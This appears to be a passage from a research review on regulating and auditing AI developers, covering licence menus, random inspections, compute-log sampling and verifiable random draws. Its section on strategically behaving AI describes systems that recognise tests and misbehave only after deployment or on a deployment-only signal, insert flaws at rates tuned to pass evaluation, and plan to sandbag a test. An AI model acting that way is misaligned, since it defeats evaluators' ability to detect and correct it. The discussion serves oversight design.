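Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, studied a regulator that can see only a model's outputs on a sample of cases. Unlike Burnat and Davidson, they include payoffs. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a published menu. The licence limits the developer's earnings based on its model's test results. The regulator aims to design a menu that makes every compliant developer want to enter and every non-compliant one want to stay out.

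The simplest such licence pays the developer up to a fixed cap if its model passes a statistical test, and nothing otherwise. One of the experiments uses a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, so the test may wrongly pass a non-compliant model at most 6% of the time. The developer of a non-compliant model then expects to earn no more than the fee, so it cannot profit from entering. Deterrence therefore depends on the cap. If market access is worth $1 billion and the test wrongly passes 1% of non-compliant models, the fee has to be at least $10 million.

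Each model produces a probability distribution of test results, and the rule divides these distributions into compliant and non-compliant. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set, known in statistics as a credal set. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

Many natural rules break this condition. Suppose a model must answer at least 70% of questions correctly in both English and Spanish. One model scores 95% in English and 65% in Spanish, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that picks one of them at random for each question scores 80% in both languages and passes. A regulator that excludes all such mixtures must also exclude an honest model that scores 80% in both languages, because the mixture and the honest model have test results that look the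 same.

A rule about the average score across both languages avoids the problem, since a mixture of failing averages also fails, but it allows a model to be poor in one language. Checklists, such as an AI law with several separate safety requirements, are vulnerable too, because a model that fails any single item is non-compliant and the combined set of failures is usually not convex.

Singh and colleagues regard the mixture as a way to evade the rule without improving either model. This seems right if the rule is about the models. But users do get 80% accuracy in both languages, so if the rule is about the service, the regulator may have no reason to object.

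An experiment compared two models that classified photographs of birds. One relied on the background of the picture, and the other had been trained to rely on it less. After an initial 300 examples, the second model's licence rose to the cap of 250, while the first never earned back its fee of 15. The experiment shows that the method can separate two known models. It assumes that the regulator tests the same system that customers use, which was the point in dispute over Llama 4. A later section covers how an auditor can check this by disguising test requests as ordinary use.

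### Testing an AI system that behaves strategically

In the models so far, the strategic party is a company. Other researchers have studied tests in which the AI system itself may behave differently when somebody is checking. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that people who test AI systems should plan for this and use game theory to examine their safety arguments. The argument only requires an AI to behave as if it were pursuing a goal, not to have desires or understanding.

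Simple systems can already defeat tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests. In one evolutionary simulation, researchers removed digital organisms that reproduced quickly during certain checks, and the population evolved to reproduce slowly only during those checks. Claude 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, took a biology test where a high score would supposedly prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers, but then it noted that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

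Their main example is a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. Beforehand, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the AI is aligned, meaning that it will write secure code, or misaligned, meaning that it would rather insert security flaws. The evaluator releases it only if no test reveals a flaw. What a perfect score shows depends on how a misaligned AI behaves:

- If it inserts a flaw in 1% of tasks regardless of the circumstances, it has almost no chance of passing. After a perfect score, the odds that the AI is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.
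- If it can recognise tests, it writes secure code in all of them and inserts flaws after release. The perfect score reveals nothing.
- If it cannot recognise tests and gains nothing from secure code, its best strategy is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It passes with a probability of 37% and then inserts about ten flaws in real use.

In the last case, an AI with a perfect score still has about a 27% chance of being misaligned. Ten times as many tests would deter the AI, so it would insert flaws one tenth as often. The expected number of flaws after release would fall from ten to one, but the tests would detect no more misbehaviour than before, and the pass rate would stay at 37%.

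Even this result no longer holds if real use can include a signal that never appears in a test. A misaligned AI can then behave well until it sees that signal, and further tests do not help. A developer receives a similar signal when it sees the auditor use its last inspection of the year.

Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting for stronger evidence of scheming before working on it, because successful scheming might go unnoticed and solutions take time. Some people expect that evaluators will always be able to build realistic tests or read an AI's intentions from its internal workings, while others fear that no test will work on a very capable AI and that this research will create false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider both questions open. They also warn that a tidy result about a model may not hold in reality. For example, their calculation about running more tests assumes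 that the evaluator recognises every flaw.

The case for using game theory to expose hidden assumptions is convincing, because the same perfect score can mean odds of 1 in 20,000 or no information at all, depending on those assumptions. The case for relying on the numbers it produces is weaker, because nobody can yet measure what a misaligned AI would gain from misbehaving.

### Why screening can work without commitment

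Three of that paper's five authors had earlier asked, in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), whether the evaluator must commit to its testing policy. They assume that the evaluator can run copies of an AI that have no memory of earlier tests. The AI knows how the tests work, but not whether its current task is a test or real. The evaluator cannot punish the AI, only refuse to deploy it.

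Suppose a misaligned AI gains *R* from a bad action in deployment and loses 1 from a good one, and that tests have no direct effect on its payoff. If it takes the good action with probability *p* each time and must pass *N* tests before deployment, its expected payoff is *p*^*N* × (*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*). This is highest when *p* equals *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). The AI never chooses to behave well every time, because it would then gain nothing from deployment.

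Suppose that *R* is 9, that half of all AIs are misaligned, and that the evaluator gains 0.1 from a good action in real use and loses 1 from a bad one. With ten tests, a misaligned AI behaves well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.2%.

An evaluator that has made no commitment would still choose to deploy the AI after ten passes and refuse after any failure, as a binding policy would have required. After ten passes, the chance that the AI is misaligned has fallen to 12%, and deploying it is worth about 0.08 on average. After any failure, the AI is certainly misaligned, and deploying it would lose 0.1 on average.

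Tests are also free in the model. If inspections were free in the inspection game, an auditor who had made no commitment would have no reason to skip them there either, and misreporting would disappear. If tests were expensive, an evaluator could save money by running fewer than the AI expected, so it would again need to commit in advance.

Commitment does help when even a misaligned AI might be worth deploying. If the evaluator gains 1 from a good action instead of 0.1, a binding policy can induce a misaligned AI to behave well nearly 90% of the time. The evaluator's average payoff then approaches 0.9, compared with at most 0.5 without commitment. An unbound evaluator would deploy such a useful AI regardless of the test results, so the AI would have no reason to behave well.

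### What changes when the tested party is a company

Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers earlier tests, which makes it more like a company with staff and records. The evaluator can still create uncertainty by drawing the number of tests at random. If the evaluator commits to drawing a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, the misaligned AI in the first example misbehaves at the first opportunity, and the evaluator catches it unless the draw is zero.

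But when the draw is zero, the evaluator must deploy an untested AI, at an expected loss of 0.45. An unbound evaluator would run a test instead. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, testing an AI that remembers is no better for the evaluator than deciding on its initial beliefs alone. As in the inspection game, a randomisation device is useless here unless the evaluator is bound to it. But the evaluator is tempted to test more often than the draw requires, whereas the auditor in the inspection game is tempted to inspect less often.

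An audit of a company's reports differs from both versions because every report is real. The auditor draws at random after the developer has filed, so it can keep the developer uncertain about the audit without erasing any memory of previous ones. The auditor can also fine the developer, which the evaluator in Chen and colleagues' model cannot do to an AI.

However, an auditor cannot run 50 copies of a company to measure how often it lies, as it could with an AI. It sees only a few reports a year, and each inspection takes staff time, so it is still tempted to skip inspections. The finding that screening works without commitment therefore applies to free, repeated tests of an AI without memory, but not to occasional, expensive audits of a company.

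Many real evaluations involve both an AI and its developer. An evaluator may be able to copy a model and reset its memory, but the developer remembers earlier evaluations and can train the next model to pass them. The evaluator then faces a strategic developer even if the AI itself has no strategy.

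## Documents: what laws, audits and proposals for AI developers say about timing

None of the laws, bills and company pledges below requires an auditor to inspect an AI developer at random. The EU's AI Act allows unannounced inspections of some AI systems but does not require them. Two research proposals include random checks. In one, auditors would have to carry out every audit that a random draw selects. In the other, they would re-check a random sample of the work logged in a data centre.

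How well any of these laws, audits or proposals could deter misreporting depends on who chooses the date of a check, whether the developer knows that date, whether the auditor must carry out the check, and what consequences the developer faces for a false report.

### Laws and bills

The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance with the Act or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can request access to the model and its source code. The request must give reasons and set a deadline, so the developer knows that an evaluation is coming.

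The Office chooses the date, but it does not have to evaluate any developer. It can check compliance only after asking the developer for information and finding the answer insufficient. A developer may therefore avoid the check by giving a false answer that looks complete. The Office can investigate risks without this step, in particular after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers companies that test high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, in real-world conditions. National authorities must have the power to inspect these tests unannounced, on site or remotely. The article does not set how often they must inspect or require them to choose tests at random.

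Illinois requires at least one audit a year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits become compulsory in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Act as the first US law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

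The audit rules in LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315* (2026) cover access and how results are reported, retained and published, but not surprise visits. The developer hires the auditor, so they presumably agree on a date. An expected annual audit can still deter misreports that leave lasting traces, but a developer can restore a setting or safeguard before the auditor arrives.

A bigger concern is who hires the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid often passed plants that were over the pollution limit. Illinois requires an independent auditor, but that firm may still want the developer to hire it again next year.

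Illinois also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If a developer doesn't report an incident, the annual audit may be the state's best chance of finding it. An auditor with the developer's internal records could compare the date when staff first noticed a problem with the date of the report.

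Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who may audit AI, and neither, as introduced, requires random or unannounced inspection. SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with each body proposing its own approach to auditing. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 would allow random inspection, because a private body could include an inspection probability in the plan it submits to the state. The state could then hold the body to that probability, which would be a form of commitment.

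The maximum penalties for false reports differ widely. A developer that gives the European Commission misleading information about a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's existing law on frontier AI forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose that a false report is worth 10 million to a developer, in either currency, and that a developer caught by an inspection loses this gain and pays the maximum fine. If the maximum fine is 1 million, the probability of inspection must be at least 91% to deter false reporting. If it is 3% of a turnover of 20 billion, a probability of 1.6% is enough. Bad publicity would lower both probabilities.

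The European figure is encouraging only if the auditor is bound to its policy. The AI Office decides case by case, and a heavier fine may just lead an unbound auditor to inspect less often.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators from outside organisations in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge includes random inspections.

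Standing access makes checks easier and lets evaluators choose when to run them. In the inspection game, easier checks greatly reduced misreporting even though the auditor had made no binding commitment. But the developer in that game could not withdraw access, whereas a company can withdraw from a voluntary pledge to provide it.

If a developer sent its evaluators away just before reporting on a dangerous capability, regulators and customers would at least notice and draw their own conclusions. They would be less likely to notice if the developer gradually reduced the evaluators' access, for example by taking longer to answer requests or leaving evaluators out of meetings. A pledge would be stronger if the evaluators could publish the dates of their requests and of the developer's answers.

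Embedded evaluators also find it hard to hide what they are checking, because staff asked for a particular log can guess the subject of the inquiry. Evaluators could disguise their interest by routinely asking for more material than they need, or by copying records automatically before deciding which to read.

### Proposals for how often to audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they accept less without checking and examine more of the company. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception.

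Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 involves more access to confidential information and an assessment of the company as a whole. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

The levels describe the depth of an audit, not its timing. For timing, the proposal combines three arrangements:

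- Periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture.
- Reviews triggered by events, such as a new release or a serious incident.
- Continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's settings.

None of these timing rules depends on a random draw. A developer can foresee periodic reviews, and it controls the timing of reviews triggered by its own releases. A review triggered by an incident may give the developer another reason not to disclose the incident. Continuous monitoring leaves no period unobserved, but it covers only what a machine can measure.

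Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A developer could then not keep advertising a good result after changing the audited system. They note that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

They recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors. Such a body could carry out backchecks like those in Gujarat and refuse accreditation to an auditor whose results the backchecks did not confirm.

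Companies can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. It normally works from a twelve-month plan that the board approves. In other industries, such departments typically review high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years.

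Annual reviews may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between annual audits. As alternatives, they discuss half-yearly or quarterly audits, rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an unexpected event, and continuous automated auditing. But more frequent audits take staff away from other work, including safety work.

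Random audits are not among these options, but they would fit into the same plan. A board could approve the number of audits and leave the choice of teams to a draw during the year. With eight unannounced audits for forty teams, each team would have a 20% chance of an audit that year. The board could hold the audit department to the plan by checking whether all eight audits had taken place. This would not protect against a board that wanted the company to misreport.

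The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows such a scheme. Companies that sign it must assign someone to assess how they manage severe risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lets companies decide how to organise this.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditors who come closest to the bound auditor of the theory. AI systems now write most of the new code at leading developers, and staff may approve work that they do not understand. The auditors would therefore question the people responsible for a piece of work, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis, and those people could not use AI to answer.

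After studying a piece of work, auditors could usually decide not to hold a meeting and instead file a short report explaining why. But if a policy required them to select some audits at random, they would have to schedule every audit selected that way.

The auditors would prepare without telling the staff, who would learn of the audit only when the auditors arranged the meeting. The meeting would have to take place too soon for the staff to catch up on work they had not understood. If it did not happen in time, the company would face the same restrictions as after a failed audit until the meeting took place.

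After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until its staff had fixed the problem. A department that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything. But the company's own managers would enforce these penalties, and the auditors could only monitor whether they did, so the proposal binds the developer to the penalties less firmly than it binds the auditor to the random draw.

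A failed audit is also different from a misreport, since people can honestly overestimate how well they understand something, so the paper argues against disciplining staff who fail. It still predicts that audits will change behaviour, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more carefully.

The paper calculates that 17 random audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of all items would fail. This is correct, since 1 − 0.75^17 is 99.2%. The result is much weaker when failures are rarer:

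| Share of items that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.2% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 2% | 29% | 228 |

At 17 audits a quarter, 228 audits would take more than three years. If all 17 audits in a quarter find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%. The paper recommends using warning signs to choose what to audit when failures are rare.

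These figures apply only if an audit always detects a failure. If half of the failing teams could still prepare well enough to pass at short notice, the chance in the first row would fall from 99% to 90%.

The auditor is also much more likely to find some failure than to catch any particular team. If a developer completes 200 pieces of work in a quarter and the auditor draws 17 at random, each piece has an 8.5% chance of being selected. The audit would deter a team from knowingly skipping its review only if the team's loss from failing were at least eleven times its gain from skipping.

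### Re-checking a sample of logged work

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how an auditor could check what a data centre has computed without seeing its secrets. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He designed the system for an agreement between rival states such as the US and China, but an auditor and a company could follow the same steps:

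1. Devices on the network cables copy the data that enters and leaves the AI servers. They calculate a hash of each batch, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
2. The devices send only the hashes to the auditor. The developer keeps the data and writes a list of what each batch contains.
3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The developer must load the matching data into a sealed computer system on its own premises.
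4. Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, repeat the computation and check it against the rules. They release a brief verdict only if they agree.

A developer that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. The developer has to finalise its records before anybody knows which ones the auditor will pick, so it cannot correct only those. In the earlier benchmark with private schedules, the auditor had to keep its picks secret until the developer had reported. Here, the auditor can make its picks after the developer reports.

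In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for customers who pay a cloud company to train or run a model. The company records hashes during the work, and the customer later has a selection of the work recomputed in a protected area of a processor. Recording the hashes slowed the training of a 14-billion-parameter language model by 11% to 28%, depending on the settings.

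Under one proposal, customers would ideally start checking only after the company has submitted all its hashes. If checks begin during training, the company may notice which parts the customer tends to examine and tamper with others. Embedded evaluators face the same problem when staff can see their requests.

Neither system obliges the auditor to check anything, but both automate most of the work, so the auditor has less reason to skip a check.

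### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose the log contains *N* records, of which *k* break the rules, and the auditor checks *n* of them at random. The chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that the whole sample comes from the *N* − *k* records that comply. When the sample is a small part of the log, the result is close to 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*, the formula behind the table above.

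In an example from Jin and colleagues, a cloud company tampers with 100 of 1,000 parts of a computation. A customer who checks ten parts has about a 65% chance of detecting the tampering. If the company tampers with only one part, the same check has a 1% chance of detecting it. A company that understands the system will therefore tamper with as few parts as possible.

For the same reason, sampling works much better against large violations than small ones. An auditor who samples 3,000 records from a log of a million has a 95% chance of catching a secret training run that accounts for 1,000 of them. But if a developer runs thirty versions of a test and publishes only the best result, the chance of drawing any of those runs is below 9%, even if each has its own record. The auditor would do better to ask for every record of tests on that model, including the discarded results.

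How much an audit can establish depends more on the number of checks than on the size of the data centre. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 processors that handles about 17 billion requests a day. With 100 of those processors set aside for checks, the auditor could verify about 11,000 requests. If none of these broke the rules, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests did. That would still allow for nearly 5 million violations a day.

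### The assumption that one detection is ruinous

Both proposals rely on a severe reaction to a single detection. Jin and colleagues write that one detection "permanently destroys trust" in a cloud company. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to remain undetected.

Like the developer in the inspection game, such an adversary weighs the risk of being caught against the gain, but the chance of being caught is much smaller and the penalty much larger. If an auditor has a 0.3% chance of drawing the one false record in a log, the penalty must be more than 330 times the gain to deter the developer. For the thirty test runs, the threshold is about 11 times the gain, if drawing any one of them would reveal the selective report.

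Being caught would probably not harm a company that much. Two states might end an agreement after one proven violation, but companies often survive scandals. Volkswagen, for example, still sells cars after being caught cheating on emissions tests. An auditor of AI developers should therefore base its sampling rate on the penalty it can impose, and not assume that exposure would ruin the company.

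One reader of the proposal also pointed out that a misaligned AI might not care about being caught. It could break rules through permitted channels and leave an accurate log. Random sampling might still detect this if the auditor recognised the harmful behaviour, but the threat of detection might not deter the AI.

### False alarms, exact repetition and undeclared hardware

A check can fail without any cheating, because a hardware fault can corrupt a record or the auditor's software can misjudge one. Sampling loses much of its deterrent effect if developers can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but honest developers will not tolerate for long an auditor who treats every mismatch as cheating.

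Readers pressed this point in comments on the version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that Cankaya posted online. Some of his proposed checks would use AI programs to judge whether a computation had a forbidden purpose, and these judgements can be wrong. One reader argued that a cheater could make its violations look like ordinary errors until the auditor learned to ignore the alarms.

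False alarms could outnumber real violations. Suppose an auditor makes 11,000 checks a day, 0.028% of requests break the rules, and 0.1% of checks on honest requests raise a false alarm. On an average day, the auditor would see about three real violations and eleven false alarms.

Cankaya accepts that this is a problem. He proposes that both sides test the system to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agree on a procedure in which the developer discloses more and more until they can tell error from malice. He does not set out the steps, so his proposal does not yet answer the objection. Repeating a check would eliminate most false alarms caused by random faults, because the same fault is unlikely to occur twice, but not those caused by a program that makes the same misjudgement each time. False alarms are therefore a smaller problem for simple factual checks, such as whether a developer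 ran the model it named, than for judgements about purpose.

A reader also objected that the auditor may not be able to repeat a computation exactly. The reader argued that every part of the software would have to give identical results, and that this burden would drive work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results when the same set-up is run again. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is harder to repeat exactly.

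Jin and colleagues allow small differences instead of requiring exact repetition. But when they checked the output of models using a common low-precision number format, the differences were large enough for a cheater to exploit. A more precise format reduced them by a factor of at least a thousand.

Undeclared hardware is a more basic limitation. An auditor cannot learn about computers missing from the log by checking more of its records. One reader concluded that the parties would have to track AI chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem is important but left it out of his proposal, calling it more political than technical.

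A company may find it harder to hide a data centre than a state would, because an auditor could compare the company's declared capacity with its suppliers' records. This comparison should reveal a cluster large enough to train a leading model, though it would not reveal a small one.

### Sampling, standing access and whole-lab inspection

Random sampling, standing access and whole-lab inspection suit different claims. In a whole-lab inspection, auditors examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments so far, because nobody has compared the three methods at an AI developer.

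| What the auditor wants to check | Sampling logged work | Standing access | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large secret training run | Strong, if the log covers all the hardware | Moderate | Moderate |
| A published test score | Weak, unless the auditor requests the relevant records | Strong | Moderate |
| A safeguard that staff can switch off | Moderate, if the log shows its effects | Strong | Weak |
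| An unreported incident | Weak | Strong, if it includes usage logs and staff | Moderate |
| Whether managers follow their own safety rules | None | Moderate | Strong |

Whole-lab inspections are slow and difficult to hide, since auditors need to interview staff and read confidential documents. The developer can restore a safeguard before the auditors arrive, but rewriting a year of board minutes and internal messages would be harder. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about governance to stay valid longest and findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, so an announced annual inspection is better suited to governance than to model behaviour.

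However, governance documents alone can mislead, so auditors also need to test whether controls work in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. It had written security policies and a register of risks but had left known weaknesses unrepaired.

Standing access is the most flexible of the three, but few developers have offered anything close to it. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, read the internal reasoning of two models, but only for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, another evaluation organisation, relied largely on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of questions when it reviewed one of the company's risk reports. Limits like these protect company secrets, but a developer that grants access for a fixed period knows when the checks will end.

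The three methods could support one another. An embedded evaluator could confirm that the log covers all the servers, and a log with fixed hashes would stop the developer from editing old records before a whole-lab inspection.

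## Methods for binding an auditor to a secret draw

A random inspection policy works best when the developer believes that the auditor will carry out every inspection the draw selects, can check afterwards that it did, and cannot find out the selection in advance. These conditions are hard to meet together because a public draw may reveal the schedule, but an auditor that keeps the draw secret can skip an inspection without anyone noticing.

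### Separating the draw from the inspection

In their 2021 working paper on inspection schedules, Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that the most convincing source of random inspection dates is an impartial third party, so that one body plans the inspections and another carries them out. Depending on the size of the bank, either the European Central Bank or BaFin, the national financial supervisor, schedules audits of German banks. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, always carries them out. The body that orders an audit doesn't pay for it, so it has no reason to cancel one that looks pointless.

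For AI, a national audit office could draw the reports and a technical institute could examine them. The institute would have to be required to examine whichever reports are drawn, because in the inspection game an outside body that only advised the auditor changed nothing. This arrangement also lets more people know the schedule, and in that game even a 5% risk of a leak tripled the auditor's expected loss. The audit office could limit the risk by naming each report only on the day of the inspection.

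Wagner and Knoepfle warn against two similar-looking arrangements. If a government hands the whole job to an independent agency, the agency has the same reason to skip inspections. If it pays the auditor for each inspection, the payment has to match the cost exactly. An inspection costs 1 unit in the inspection game, so an auditor paid 0.9 saves money by skipping one, and an auditor paid 1.1 gains by inspecting reports outside the draw.

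### Public records and public lotteries

A regulator can also inspect a fixed number of firms at a time and publish the results. Firms don't know when they will be inspected, but anyone can count the inspections. This method suits regulators that oversee many firms. According to Wagner and Knoepfle, the US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. They expect random oversight to be much harder to sustain in an industry with a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing.

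In frontier AI, publishing the number of inspections in advance can help if the auditor draws after every developer has filed. Suppose ten developers report each month and the auditor then picks two of them. Each developer faces a 20% chance of inspection, and if the auditor publishes only one inspection that month, everyone knows that it skipped one. If the auditor instead made a separate draw for each developer with the same 20% chance, about 11% of months would have no inspections, so a month without any would be little proof that the auditor had skipped one. The fixed total also makes the auditor's workload predictable. Knowing how many inspections remain doesn't help a developer, because it has already filed its report.

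The count cannot show that the auditor chose the two developers at random. A favoured developer that the auditor never picked would go a whole year without inspection, but that would also happen by chance about 7% of the time. A public lottery removes this doubt. In Brazil's audit lottery, everyone could see which municipalities the agency had to audit, and higher odds of an audit reduced irregular procurement.

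If the evidence lasts, a public lottery is probably the best method. When developers have lodged their test records with an outside body, the auditor can draw the reports on camera the next morning, without cryptography. If neither side trusts the other's lottery machine, they can run the draw together. Each secretly writes down a digit, both reveal their digits at the same time, and the last digit of the sum decides the draw. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. Wagner and Knoepfle doubt that a regulator and a company would go to this trouble.

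In a public lottery, the developer learns the result as soon as the auditor does. This makes the method unsuitable for checking something the developer can change quickly, such as a safety filter. For that, the draw has to stay secret until the auditor arrives.

### Nuclear inspections at short notice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long used short notice for this reason. The IAEA Bulletin (2022) describes inspectors as travelling "sometimes at a moment's notice". In the 1980s, operators of plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours, during either a routine visit or a random, unannounced one.

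This history comes from *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006), which also proposes a stricter system. The operator would record the state of the plant every day in a tamper-resistant computer, called a mailbox. Inspectors would arrive at random times, open the mailbox and compare the day's entry with what they found. Cameras would show whether anybody removed undeclared cylinders of uranium after a visit was announced but before the inspectors arrived.

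In their example, a plant has hidden a fifth of its capacity and needs 19 days to secretly produce the amount of enriched uranium that the IAEA aims to detect. The operator stops during the two weeks of the announced annual inspection, which leaves 351 days. With *r* random inspections a year, the chance of catching the operator in the act is

1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*,

which reaches 50% at 13 inspections.

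The same formula would apply to a developer that switched off a safeguard for 19 days. If the safeguard were off for only two days, 13 inspections would have about a 7% chance of catching it, so an auditor needs records that outlast short violations. Similarly, in Boyer and colleagues' scheme, operators would keep each cylinder on site for an agreed time so that inspectors could find it. That time would be 32 days with six inspections a year, or 11 days with eighteen. An AI developer can store logs much more cheaply than a plant can store uranium, so it could reasonably agree to keep them for years.

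The proposal does less to bind the inspectors. The operator and the IAEA would agree on a number of inspections a year. The operator could count the inspections but would have to trust that their dates were random.

### China's "double random, one public"

Under a rule called "double random, one public", Chinese regulators draw both the firm and the inspectors at random and publish the results. Shenzhen's market regulator (2024) issued a local standard for these inspections, which took effect in December 2024.

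Drawing inspectors at random makes it harder for a firm to cultivate the person who will check it, as some Chinese cities seem to have done with the companies running their air monitors. Publication lets outsiders confirm that inspections are taking place. Beijing's culture and tourism bureau (2025) published a list of its inspections for August 2025, giving each business, the date, the result, whether the inspectors went in person and whether the inspection was double random. Four of the first eleven inspections were double random. Inspectors found problems in two of those four and in none of the other seven, but these numbers are too small to show that random selection finds more. Readers also cannot check from the list whether the bureau drew the four by chance.

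It is unclear whether Chinese regulators have applied the rule to algorithms or AI services. China's national market regulator, which is familiar with random inspection, co-signed the Cyberspace Administration of China's (2021) rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. That does not show that anyone has drawn an AI company for inspection. Choosing inspectors at random would also achieve little in a country where only a handful of people are qualified to test an advanced model.

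### A draw that only the auditor can compute

A verifiable random function is a cryptographic tool that can keep a draw secret and still let others check it later. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, gives a technical specification. The function turns any input into a number that looks random. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the number, but the holder can also produce a proof that anyone can check with a matching public key. For each key and input, only one number will pass the check.

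An auditor could use it as follows:

1. The auditor creates a secret key and publishes the public one. It also publishes its rule, which is to inspect any report whose number falls in the lowest fifth of the range.
2. The developer files its March report.
3. A random value that neither side controls appears in public, such as the result of a national lottery.
4. The auditor enters this value, the developer's name and the month into the function. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result is 0.14. This is below 0.2, so the auditor has to inspect.
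5. After the inspection, the auditor publishes the proof, and anyone can confirm that the number was 0.14.

The auditor must publish a proof for every report, including those it did not inspect. If April's number was 0.08, which required an inspection, and nobody inspected the report, the proof reveals the omission. A missing proof has to count as a missed inspection, or the auditor could skip a required inspection and claim to have lost its key.

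The auditor can release the public value weeks before a surprise check on a safeguard, because the developer can't learn anything from it without the key.

The method needs both the secret key and the public value. An auditor that chose a random seed by itself could try seeds until it found a schedule it liked. With an inspection probability of 0.2, about one seed in fifteen gives a particular developer a whole year without inspection, and a computer would find such a seed immediately. A public value prevents this, but if the draw depended only on that value, the developer could use the published rule to work out the schedule.

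| What determines the draw | Can the auditor manipulate it? | Can the developer predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| A seed the auditor chooses | Yes | No |
| A public random value | No | Yes, once the value appears |
| A secret key and a public random value | No, if the auditor published its public key first | No, unless someone leaks the key or the result |

The auditor must fix its key before the public value appears. Otherwise, it could try out keys instead of seeds. If the input were predictable, such as the month alone, the auditor could likewise look for a key that gave a lenient draw before publishing anything. Someone who could influence the public value could not steer the draw without also knowing the key.

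Goldberg and colleagues caution that some versions of the function are safe only if the holder generated the key properly. In the version based on RSA encryption, a maliciously chosen key might allow several valid numbers for one input, letting the auditor pick the one it preferred. The version based on elliptic curves prevents this. With an additional check on the public key, its results also remain unpredictable however the auditor made the key, as long as the input is unpredictable. The elliptic curve version is therefore the better choice for binding an auditor whom others may not trust.

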